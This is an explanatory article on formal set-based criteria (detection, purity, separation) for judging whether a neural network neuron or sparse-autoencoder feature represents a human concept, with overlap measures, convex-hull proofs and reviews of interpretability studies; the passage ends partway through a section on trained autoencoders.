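# Formal criteria for whether a neural network represents a human concept

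## Concepts and neurons as sets of inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and each number comes from one neuron. Interpretability researchers often report that a neuron "represents" a human concept, such as dogs, the colour blue or sarcasm. Most formal criteria for testing such a claim compare the set of inputs to which the concept applies with the set on which the neuron is active. The criteria differ in how closely the two sets must match and over what range of inputs.

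*Zoom In* (2020) describes a dog-head detector in an image-recognition network, "assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue". Saying that a neuron in such a network represents dogs could mean several things. It could mean that the neuron is active on every picture of a dog, though it might then also be active on wolves, or on everything with fur. It could mean that the neuron is active on dogs and on nothing else, in which case it matters whether "nothing else" covers only the pictures tested or any picture at all. Or it could be a claim about the network's behaviour, for instance that switching the neuron off would stop the network from recognising dogs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two of these readings for language models. On the observational reading, the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. On the interventional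 reading, the neuron is a causal link between the concept and the model's behaviour. Criteria that compare sets of inputs fall under the observational reading.

### What a neuron computes

At a given layer, the network holds its input as an activation vector, a list x of d numbers. The space of all such lists is the activation space, and every input lands at some point in it. (In a language model each token, a word or piece of a word, has its own vector at each layer, so "an input" often means one token in its context.) A simple neuron multiplies each entry of x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b, the bias. In vector notation the total is w·x + b. The neuron then passes this total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero:

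output = max(0, w·x + b)

A neuron fires on an input when its output exceeds a threshold, and its activation set is the set of all inputs on which it fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) uses the neuroscience term "receptive field" for this set, with the threshold at zero.

For a ReLU neuron with a threshold of zero, the activation set has a very plain shape. The neuron fires exactly when

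w·x + b > 0.

The points where w·x + b equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. If u and v both lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(u − v) = 0, so the boundary is perpendicular to w. The neuron fires at exactly the points on the side that w points towards, a region called a half-space. For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the point (2, 2) gives 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, so the neuron fires with output 4, while the point (1, 1) gives −3, so the output is zero. The boundary's distance from the origin is the size of the bias divided by the length of w, which here is 10/5 = 2.

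A half-space is also convex. If the neuron fires at two points, it fires at every point on the line segment between them, because w·x + b at an intermediate point is a weighted average of two positive numbers. Raising the threshold from zero to some positive τ still gives a half-space. The condition becomes w·x + (b − τ) > 0, which moves the boundary in the direction of w without tilting it.

The half-space is in the space of vectors that the neuron receives. In pixel space, the same activation set can have a very irregular boundary because the earlier layers transform the images nonlinearly. This is how a flat boundary in the neuron's input space could be related to a concept such as "dog".

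Many neurons resist a simple name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person; researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation vectors in a longer but mostly empty form. Its encoder turns x into a vector z, usually with several times as many entries as x, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from z. In the standard version, training minimises

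‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets the price of activity. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding; the second pushes most entries of z to zero. The hope is that each remaining active entry will correspond to one recognisable thing. The literature usually calls these entries "features" or "latents", but each is a single number that the encoder computes from x, so each counts as a neuron here too.

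In a ReLU SAE, every encoder neuron has the form above, so its activation set is a half-space. The same is true of a JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each neuron. A Top-K SAE computes w·x + b for every neuron, keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so whether a neuron fires also depends on the values of the other neurons. With K = 1 and no biases, neuron i fires where (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x > 0 for every other neuron j. Each of these inequalities defines a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, and their intersection is a pyramid with its tip at the origin. With a larger K, a neuron can be in the top K alongside many different combinations of other neurons, and Hindupur and colleagues therefore describe its activation set as a union of high-dimensional pyramids. This set still has flat sides, but it is not a half-space.

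### Why researchers treat a concept as a set

A neuron has an activation set by construction, but it is less obvious that a concept such as "dog" should be a set of inputs. Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human language has a word for. Researchers treat concepts as sets mostly because, in practice, they name neurons and check those names by looking at example inputs.

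To name a neuron in a vision model, the existing approach, as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes it, is roughly to run a collection of images through the network, pick the k images that activate the neuron most, and ask a language model what they have in common. Sometimes the parts of each image where the neuron is inactive are masked first. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used a similar method for language models, with GPT-4 explaining all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning that, by GPT-4's estimate, they accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour on the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the method to SAE neurons. Llama 3.1 70B writes each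 explanation from 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.

A name based only on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may not fit the rest of its activation set. A neuron whose top images are all dogs could also fire weakly on thousands of cats. The 2024 study reduces this risk by sampling passages from different levels of activation. It also reports that its method misses neurons that depend on more than 32 tokens of context.

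Checking whether a name fits a neuron also involves sorting inputs. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automated explanations, treats an explanation as a classifier that should pick out most of the text on which the neuron fires and little of the text on which it does not. An older method for vision models, network dissection, starts from images in which people have outlined heads, trees and so on. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) explain in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the method marks the image regions where a filter (a neuron that the network applies at every position of the image) exceeds a threshold, then measures how much these regions overlap with the human outlines across the whole dataset. If the overlap is high enough, the method credits the filter with the concept.

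Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, express 19 methods for evaluating neuron explanations in one notation. Each method uses two lists with one entry per input: how strongly the neuron responds to that input, and how far the concept applies to it. Several of the methods round both lists to zeros and ones, so each list defines a subset of the inputs. Rounding loses the difference between a barely active neuron and a saturated one, since both count as firing, but it also makes the claim "this neuron represents dogs" precise enough that it can be false.

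*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into a definition. It defines a human concept as a set of data points, the concept set C, and learning the concept as aligning an activation set with C. The definition can be useful without settling the older question of whether a concept is anything more than its instances.

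### Measures and overlap

Two sets of inputs can differ in ways that hardly matter. Quantifying how much a mismatch matters requires a measure, a rule that gives each set of inputs a probability. The data domain X is the set of inputs under study, such as all the photographs in a collection or all the tokens in a body of text, each represented by its activation vector. The measure μ gives the probability that an input from X falls in a given set. A second measure, ν, covers the whole activation space, including regions that contain no input from X. The data largely determine μ but not ν, which researchers have to choose.

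A set can have probability zero without being empty. If points are spread continuously over a square, the chance that a random point falls exactly on a particular line is zero, even though the line contains infinitely many points. A neuron's boundary likewise has probability zero when the inputs are spread continuously through the space, so it makes no difference whether the neuron fires at w·x + b = 0. Formal criteria therefore often require a condition to hold "apart from inputs of probability zero". This exception has no effect in a finite collection where every input has positive probability, because only the empty set then has probability zero.

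A small finite example is enough to define the standard measures of overlap. Let X contain 100 equally likely inputs, and let C be the set of 20 that are dogs. A neuron fires on a set A of 40 inputs, including every dog. C and A share 20 inputs and together cover 40. The neuron has no misses (dogs on which it does not fire) and 20 false alarms (other inputs on which it fires).

| Quantity | Definition | Neuron A |
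|---|---|---|
| Recall | μ(C ∩ A) / μ(C) | 20/20 = 1 |
| Precision | μ(C ∩ A) / μ(A) | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Symmetric difference | μ(C △ A), the probability of a miss or a false alarm | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | μ(C ∩ A) / μ(C ∪ A) | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| F1 | 2μ(C ∩ A) / (μ(C) + μ(A)) | 40/60 ≈ 0.67 |

Recall is the share of dogs on which the neuron fires, and precision is the share of inputs it fires on that are dogs. The symmetric difference, C △ A, is the set of inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Its probability is an error rate over all 100 inputs, with zero the best value. IoU and F1 each combine misses and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect match. Each score determines the other. Since μ(C) + μ(A) equals μ(C ∪ A) + μ(C ∩ A), dividing the top and bottom of the F1 formula by μ(C ∪ A) gives F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). For neuron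 A that is 1/1.5, or 0.67 again.

Papers differ in which measure they call "recall" and which they call "precision". In the table, the neuron is the detector and the concept is the truth it should detect. Oikarinen and colleagues instead ask how well the concept predicts the neuron's firing, so their recall is the table's precision and vice versa. In one of their examples, a neuron fires on the two dogs and the cat in a set of six animal pictures. For the explanation "dog", they report a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. By the table's definitions, recall is 1, because the neuron fires on both dogs, and precision is 0.67, because one of its three firings is on a cat. IoU is 0.67 either way, because it treats the two sets alike.

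### Three criteria and their rivals

Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways in which an activation set can match a concept set. Detection requires the activation set to cover the concept set, apart from inputs of probability zero. Separation requires the two sets to be equal within the data domain. Approximation is defined over the whole activation space and requires the symmetric difference of the two sets to have at most a stated probability under ν. Neuron A detects dogs but does not separate them. We cannot tell from the 100 inputs whether it approximates them, because that depends on what lies outside X. The same criteria apply to a unit, a chosen group of neurons whose activation set consists of the inputs on which all of them fire.

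One rival account identifies a concept with a direction in activation space rather than a set of inputs. Lee and colleagues describe an early version, the concept activation vector. To find the vector for "stripes", one trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activation vectors of striped images from those of other images, then takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. A ReLU neuron also has a direction, w, but its activation set depends on the bias as well, so the direction alone does not determine which inputs count as striped. A different objection is that a match between sets does not show whether the network uses the neuron's output. Barez and colleagues address this by defining a feature as both predictive of a concept and "causally relevant" to it. Neuron A could fire on every dog and still fail that test if nothing later in the network depended on its output.

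## Detection, or firing on every instance of a concept

A neuron detects a concept if it fires on every instance of the concept, however many other inputs it also fires on. Zhang and colleagues state the criterion for units. Write θ for a unit's activation set, so that C \ θ contains the concept's inputs on which at least one neuron in the unit stays silent. The concept C is detected if some nonempty unit satisfies

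μ(C \ θ) = 0.

The definition requires a unit to be nonempty because otherwise every network would detect every concept. Removing a neuron from a unit never shrinks the unit's activation set, because fewer neurons then have to fire. With no neurons left, every input meets the condition, so the activation set is the whole data domain X, which contains every instance of every concept.

The allowance for sets of probability zero matters when the data are continuous. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2, the concept covers 0 to 1 inclusive, and a unit fires strictly between −1 and 1. The unit misses the point 1, because a ReLU neuron never fires on its boundary, but it still detects the concept because a single point has probability zero. In a finite collection of photographs, each photograph has positive probability, so a unit that misses even one photograph of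 a dog does not detect the concept "dog".

Grouping neurons into a unit does not help with detection, because the unit misses every input that any of its neurons misses. It can detect a concept only if each of its neurons already does so alone. Grouping is useful for removing false alarms.

### Three test cases

A neuron that fires on every input detects every concept, because it never misses an instance. If no activation vector x is longer than R, then w·x is never below −‖w‖R, so any bias larger than ‖w‖R keeps the total positive and the neuron always fires. For example, if w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the vectors have length at most 10, a bias of 51 is enough. Anyone free to choose the weights and bias can therefore build a detector for any concept on bounded data. Detection is informative only about neurons that a trained network already has, and only when considered together with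 how often they fire.

Neuron A, from the earlier example of 100 photographs, also passes, because its 20 false alarms do not count against it.

In a larger collection of 10,000 photographs, 2,000 show dogs. A third neuron fires on 1,980 of the dog photographs and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.99 and its F1 is about 0.995, compared with 0.67 for neuron A. Most people would call it the dog neuron, but it does not meet the detection criterion, because the 20 dog photographs it misses have probability 0.002 and the criterion requires zero.

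Strict detection thus allows too many false alarms and, for most practical purposes, too few misses. Zhang and colleagues relax it when they test SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they look for the neuron with the smallest activation set that still covers 70% of the concept's tokens. Requiring the smallest set keeps a neuron that always fires from qualifying automatically. They caution that an SAE may still hold information about a concept even if no neuron fires on every instance of it. One known cause of such misses is feature absorption, in which a neuron for a general concept, such as mathematics, does not fire on inputs where a neuron for a narrower concept, such as algebra, fires instead.

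A neuron can also detect more than one concept, and more than one neuron can detect the same concept. A neuron that fires on every dog fires on every poodle and every puppy, so it detects those concepts as well. If the other 20 photographs that neuron A fires on include all the wolves in the collection, A detects wolves too. A second neuron that fires on the same 20 dogs and on 30 pieces of furniture detects dogs just as well as A does. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, three neurons all cover the concept "tiger", and one of them also covers cars.

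### Purity, the opposite one-sided criterion

A neuron is pure for a concept if the inputs that activate it most strongly all show the concept, whether or not it fires on every instance. These inputs are the top k when ranked by activation. Barring ties, they are the inputs whose activation exceeds some threshold τ, usually well above the threshold for firing. Purity is therefore precision at τ, and the criterion requires it to be 1.

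This definition does not limit how many instances of a concept a neuron can miss. Suppose a neuron fires on five of the 20 dogs in the small collection and on nothing else. Its top five photographs all show dogs, so it is perfectly pure, but its recall is 0.25. Purity among a neuron's top photographs also does not guarantee precision among photographs that activate it less strongly.

This is also why inspecting top examples can measure only precision. The neuron fired on every input in the sample, so the sample cannot include a miss, which is an input that shows the concept but on which the neuron did not fire. Oikarinen and colleagues formalize this by treating the share of top examples that show the concept as an estimate of the probability of the concept given that the neuron is active. Changing the concept labels on all other inputs would not affect the score.

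In their six-picture example, a neuron fires on two dogs and a cat. It misses no dog, cat or pet, so "dogs", "cats" and "pets" all meet the detection criterion, although the first two are too narrow. Every picture it fires on shows a pet, and therefore an animal, so "animals" meets the purity criterion as well as "pets" does, despite being far too broad. Only "pets" meets both criteria. Oikarinen and colleagues turn this observation into general tests for one-sided scores.

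Vision researchers relied on purity for years. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a 2015 rule that counts a neuron as an object detector if people give the same label to more than 75% of the 60 images that activate it most strongly. They applied a similar measure to about 5,200 neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. The 1,000 categories averaged about 720 photographs each, so the top 60 could cover only about 8% of an average category. The measure made neurons look more selective than they were. Even the most selective neurons had low recall, many false alarms, or both.

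### When top examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration for language models that looking at only one collection of text can give a clear but wrong account of a neuron. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the last layer and treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, three of the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

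Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections. Some sets held the sentences that most strongly activated one of 25 neurons, some held the top sentences along one of 33 random directions in the activation space, and 29 held sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been selected. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of the random sets. A clear theme among the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is special, because an arbitrary direction produces one about as often. The annotated neurons had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

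Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the data. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region each time. Nearby sentences tend to resemble each other, which gives each top ten its own theme. Some of the patterns may also have been subjective, since the number found per direction ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another. Unusual sentences appeared in many top tens, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10%. They also found some directions with a stable meaning. In any single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, and this held in all four collections for about 2% of the pairs.

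In terms of sets, the song interpretation could be pure under one measure μ and badly wrong under another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may escape the illusion because they are tied to predicting one particular next token and because their top examples come from at least two parts of a varied corpus. It concedes that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text. Varied top examples help with the problem of narrow data, but they cannot reveal instances of the concept on which the neuron doesn't fire.

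*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested directly for misses and false alarms in 300 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, all of which had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's scale. To find misses, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, placed them in sentences and checked whether the neuron fired. To find false alarms, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. The averages were 0.64 for recall, 0.50 for precision (the paper swaps these two names) and 0.56 for F1. A neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

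A high score from GPT-4 gave no protection. Among these 300 neurons, its correlation with F1 was −0.1. The paper explains how an explanation can score well despite many misses. OpenAI's score used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". The top five passages all contain "2000" and fit perfectly. The error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random five. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is

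1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. The explanation will almost always look perfect, although the neuron misses half of what it describes.

Both studies used older models, and most current work names SAE neurons instead. The problem is smaller there, at least for the neurons researchers can test. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a neuron, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how often the neuron fired on the new text. This estimates recall without relying on anyone's name for the neuron. In an SAE with about a million neurons, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the neurons they tested did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth.

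The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues showed people 62 that had failed to activate the neuron. The raters judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the neuron. Average recall was lower in wider SAEs. Six percent of interpretable neurons missed at least half the passages, but this figure may understate the problem because the researchers excluded rare neurons and neurons that stopped firing on shortened text. These exclusions removed 79% of the candidates in the widest SAEs.

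False alarms persist as well. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of purity that averages precision over every possible threshold, so a neuron whose ten strongest activations all match the concept can still have low purity. They applied it to 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions another group had generated and scored by a method like OpenAI's. Many neurons with high scores had low purity, and the top 10% by score were on average less pure than the full sample.

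Evidence is mixed on how far to trust the strongest activations. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) finds that many tokens belonging to a concept score no higher for it than tokens that do not, and that only a small tail of very high scores clearly separates the two. This supports using the top examples as evidence of precision, but a threshold low enough to catch every instance would also admit many tokens outside the concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a neuron for science and technology whose middling activations fall on core technical text, while those near its upper limit also include business topics such as subscription plans. For that neuron, the top examples would be less representative than the middle ones. Top examples remain a convenient source of hypotheses. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) starts from them for image classifiers, then verifies each proposed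 concept in a separate step.

### Screening and ruling out

Detection is the right criterion when a miss does serious harm and a false alarm does little. If a neuron detects harmful requests, any request on which it doesn't fire is harmless, apart from cases of probability zero, and a slower check can handle the requests on which it fires. The less often it fires, the fewer requests need the slower check. Neuron A would let someone looking for dogs skip 60 of the 100 photographs, while the neuron that always fires would let them skip none. A few misses may also be acceptable when a neuron is used as a screen. The neuron that misses 1% of dogs doesn't fire on 8,020 of 10,000 photographs, and only 20 of those show a dog. The average neuron in the GPT-2 XL study would be a poor screen for the concept in its explanation, since it missed 36% of the test phrases.

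Purity suits the opposite task of collecting clear examples of a concept, especially a rare one, without needing to find them all. A strong activation is then good evidence that the concept is present, but a lack of activation is not evidence that it is absent.

Both criteria are better at ruling a neuron out than at confirming it. In a finite collection, one dog on which the neuron does not fire refutes detection, and one cat among the inputs that activate it most strongly refutes purity. To test purity, a researcher can look for false alarms among the inputs on which the neuron fires, but looking for misses to test detection requires instances of the concept that were found without using the neuron.

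## Separation, or firing on a concept's instances and nothing else in the data

A neuron separates a concept if, within the data domain, it fires on every instance of the concept and on no other input. Detection limits only misses and purity limits only false alarms, so a neuron can pass either test while failing badly on the other. Separation requires both kinds of error to have probability zero. With θ for the activation set, the criterion is

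μ(C △ θ) = 0.

Whether a neuron separates a concept depends on which inputs are in X, so a claim of separation is incomplete without specifying X. In a collection of photographs that show only dogs and cars, a neuron that fires on anything with fur separates dogs. It no longer does if the collection also includes a photograph of a cat.

A unit separates a concept when every instance activates every neuron in the unit and every non-instance (an input in X to which the concept does not apply) leaves at least one of those neurons silent. The first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, from June 2026, instead required the neurons outside the unit to stay silent on all non-instances. That wording is too strict in some cases. If an SAE has one neuron that fires on exactly the dogs and another that fires on exactly the cats, the dog neuron should count as separating dogs, but it fails the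 old condition because the cat neuron is outside the unit and fires on cats. The old wording is also too lenient. If the unit contains every neuron in the network, the condition holds automatically because no neurons are outside the unit, and separation becomes equivalent to detection. A network whose only neuron always fires would then separate every concept.

The revised definition requires that, for each non-instance, at least one selected neuron does not fire. The proofs in the first version already used this condition, so the correction did not affect the two main theorems.

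### When one neuron is enough

Both theorems use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest set that contains them and every line segment between its own points. For three points not on a line, it is a filled triangle. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

If N is the set of non-instances, a single ReLU neuron can separate C from N exactly when the convex hull of C shares no point with the closed convex hull of N. A closed hull includes its limit points, which a finite collection's hull already does. Zhang and colleagues assume that every concept is a closed and bounded set and that the data are bounded, as any finite collection is.

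One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a neuron fires on all of C and on none of N. A point u in the hull of C is a weighted average of instances xⱼ with weights λⱼ, so

w·u + b = Σ λⱼ(w·xⱼ + b) > 0,

because an average of positive numbers is positive. By the same argument, w·v + b is at most zero at every weighted average v of non-instances, and also at every limit of such averages. A point in both hulls would need a total that is both positive and not positive, so no such point exists.

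For the other direction, suppose the two hulls are disjoint. One can then build the neuron:

1. Take the closest pair of points, u* in the hull of C and v* in the closed hull of N. Such a pair exists because both sets are closed and bounded, and its distance δ is positive because the sets do not meet.
2. Let w = u* − v*, so that w points from the non-instances towards the instances.
3. Every u in the hull of C satisfies w·u ≥ w·u*. To see why, move a small fraction t of the way from u* to u, which stays inside the hull. The squared distance to v* becomes δ² + 2t·w·(u − u*) + t²‖u − u*‖². If w·(u − u*) were negative, this would be smaller than δ² for small t, and u* would not have been the closest point. The same argument on the other side gives w·v ≤ w·v* for every v in the closed hull of N.
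4. Put the boundary halfway between the two points by setting b = −(w·u* + w·v*)/2. Since w·u* − w·v* = δ², the total is at least δ²/2 on every instance and at most −δ²/2 on every non-instance.

The limit points matter when the data are continuous. Suppose the concept is the single point 0 and the non-instances are all numbers greater than 0 and up to 1. The two sets don't overlap, but any neuron that fires at 0 also fires on some numbers just above it, because its total is positive at 0 and changes continuously.

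The same condition determines whether a perfect linear probe exists. A linear probe computes w·x + b from an activation vector and predicts that the concept applies when the result is positive. If a probe makes no errors on the data, a ReLU neuron with the same weights and bias separates the concept, and the weights and bias of any separating neuron give a perfect probe. The neuron in the proof has a boundary midway between the closest points of the two hulls. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers, is designed to find this boundary when the classes can be separated without error, because it leaves the widest gap between them.

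In practice, a probe differs from a neuron because a researcher trains the probe on the concept's labels, while the neuron's network was usually trained without them. A perfect probe for dogs therefore proves that a separating neuron could exist at the probed layer, but not that the network or its SAE contains one.

### What several neurons add

A unit can separate C if and only if the convex hull of C does not intersect the closure of N, which is N together with its limit points. The convex hull of the non-instances no longer matters, so they can surround the concept as long as neither they nor their limit points fall inside its hull.

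The condition is necessary because each neuron in the unit fires on all of C and therefore on all of its hull. If a non-instance lies in that hull, every neuron fires on it and the unit gives a false alarm. If the hull contains no non-instance but does contain a limit point of N, the unit fires at that point and, by continuity, on non-instances close enough to it.

The condition is sufficient. Any non-instance y is outside the hull of C, so the construction above, with y alone in place of the closed hull of N, gives a neuron that fires on all of C but not on y. If N is finite, one unit can contain such a neuron for each non-instance. All of the unit's neurons fire on every instance, so the unit does too, and for each non-instance, the neuron built for it does not fire. If N is infinite, each neuron also does not fire anywhere in a region around its y. Because the closure of N is closed and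 bounded, finitely many of these regions cover it, so a finite unit is enough.

Four small cases show how the two conditions differ. The first three have inputs on a line, and the fourth has them at the corners of a square.

| Concept | Non-instances | One neuron | Several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4 | Yes: 6 − 2x | Not needed |
| 2, 3 | 1, 4 | No: the hull [2, 3] lies inside [1, 4] | Yes: x − 1.5 and 3.5 − x |
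| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | No | No: the hull [1, 4] contains 2 and 3 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | No: both hulls contain (0.5, 0.5) | Yes: x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ |

The proof gives the neuron that separates {1, 2} from {4}. The closest points of the two convex hulls are 2 and 4, so w = −2 and b = 6, and the totals at 1, 2 and 4 are 4, 2 and −2. For {2, 3}, one neuron excludes 1 and the other excludes 4.

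The square is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, a standard example of a concept that no single linear classifier can learn. The concept applies when exactly one of two properties is present, such as when a photograph shows a dog or a cat but not both. One neuron fires when at least one property is present and the other fires when at most one is, so both fire only when exactly one is present.

With one neuron, a concept and its complement are equally easy to separate in a finite collection, because reversing the signs of w and b swaps the two sides (after moving the boundary slightly if a non-instance lies on it). Units do not have this symmetry. For example, two neurons separate {2, 3} from {1, 4}, but no number of ReLU neurons separates {1, 4} from {2, 3}.

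The failure matters for concepts that people define by exclusion. Suppose the animals in a collection lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the dogs at 2 and 3. One unit can separate "dogs", and another can separate "animals" from vehicles at 10, but no unit can separate "animals other than dogs". In more dimensions, separating this concept is also impossible whenever a dog's activation vector is a weighted average of the vectors of cats, wolves and other animals. If the dogs lie at the edge of the animal region, the concept may be separable. Separability therefore depends on how the network arranges its activations and can't be determined from the ordinary meaning of the words.

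Grouping neurons also helps when it falls short of separation. In the earlier collection of 100 inputs, neuron A fires on all 20 dogs and on 20 other inputs, for an F1 of 0.67. Suppose neuron B fires on 45 inputs, including all the dogs, for an F1 of 40/65, or about 0.62, and that both neurons fire together on only 22 inputs, the 20 dogs and two others. The unit made of A and B then has an F1 of 40/42, or about 0.95. Adding a third neuron that fires on every dog but on neither of the two other inputs would achieve separation.

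### How many concepts a dictionary can hold

If each concept has a neuron of its own, a dictionary (the full set of neurons in an SAE) needs at least as many neurons as there are concepts, since one activation set cannot equal two different concept sets. Units allow more combinations. With d neurons and at most k neurons in a unit, the number of different nonempty units is

C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k),

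where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r neurons from d. Zhang and colleagues use this sum as an upper bound on the number of concepts that can each have a different unit. For 100 neurons in groups of up to three, it is 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750. When k is much smaller than d, the bound implies that a dictionary needs roughly (k! × number of concepts)^(1/k) neurons, and putting 166,750 concepts and k = 3 into that expression gives back about 100.

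The capacity bound counts combinations of neurons, but not all of them have useful activation sets. Many combinations never fire together, others fire on exactly the same inputs as a smaller combination, and the rest may fire on sets of inputs that no one would recognise as a concept. For example, four inputs at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line have 15 nonempty subsets. Single neurons can produce only the seven that include every input up to some point or every input from some point on. Combinations of neurons add {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, which makes ten. Adding more ReLU neurons never produces the remaining five, such as {1, 3}, because each has a gap. The bound can therefore show that a dictionary is too small for a set of concepts, but not that it is large enough.

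A bound that takes some account of geometry holds when single neurons can separate concepts pairwise, meaning that for any two concepts A and B, one neuron can fire on every input in A and on no input that is in B but not in A. If every input belongs to at least one concept, a unit that fires exactly when all of A's neurons fire, one for each other concept, separates A from everything else. With ten concepts, each uses nine neurons, so 90 are enough for all ten, or fewer if some neurons serve several units. Without the pairwise condition, the theorem guarantees only that a finite number is enough.

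### Competition between neurons

These theorems apply to ReLU SAEs and other designs in which no neuron's firing depends on the other neurons. In a Top-K SAE, a neuron's activation set is a half-space minus the regions where K or more other neurons have larger pre-activations.

Because of these gaps, a Top-K neuron can separate a concept that no ReLU unit can. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, three neurons have totals 1, x − 0.5 and 4.5 − x, and K = 2. At x = 1 the totals are 1, 0.5 and 3.5, so the neuron with the constant total is in the top two and fires. At x = 2 they are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so it does not fire. By symmetry, it fires at 4 but not at 3. It therefore separates {1, 4} from {2, 3}, which a ReLU unit cannot do. The hull of the concept still contains 2 and 3, but the argument that a unit must fire on the whole hull no longer applies.

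Competition can also do harm. Compare a ReLU unit with the Top-K unit that has the same weights and biases. The Top-K unit never fires on anything new and stays silent wherever one of its neurons fails to rank, so

new error = old error + instances lost − false alarms removed,

with each term measured by μ. If competition silences the unit of A and B on its two false alarms and on one dog, the error goes from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.01. If it removes five dogs and no false alarms, the error rises to 0.07. A unit with more than K neurons never fires at all. The comparison holds the weights fixed, whereas Top-K and ReLU SAEs trained separately will learn different ones.

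In a Top-K SAE without biases, doubling an activation vector doubles every neuron's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. A neuron therefore cannot distinguish two concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin, although a ReLU neuron with a bias can. Hindupur and colleagues, as cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that single neurons in both ReLU and Top-K SAEs can fail to separate concepts with complicated shapes. SPaDE, the design Hindupur and colleagues propose, also makes each neuron's activity depend on the others. When a neuron fails to separate a concept, the encoder's design may be responsible, and the underlying network may still hold the information in another form.

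### What trained autoencoders contain

The proofs construct neurons for a given concept, but an SAE's training loss has no term for human concepts. The proofs therefore don't show whether a trained SAE will contain a separating neuron or unit. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial points, photographs and sentences.

The artificial data consisted of points in the plane, with each concept a cluster of 10,000 points. To test separation, the researchers used eight clusters that did not overlap. They trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs with 2 to 128 neurons and various levels of sparsity, then ranked the neurons by how well each alone matched a concept (measured by F1) and combined the best few into a unit.

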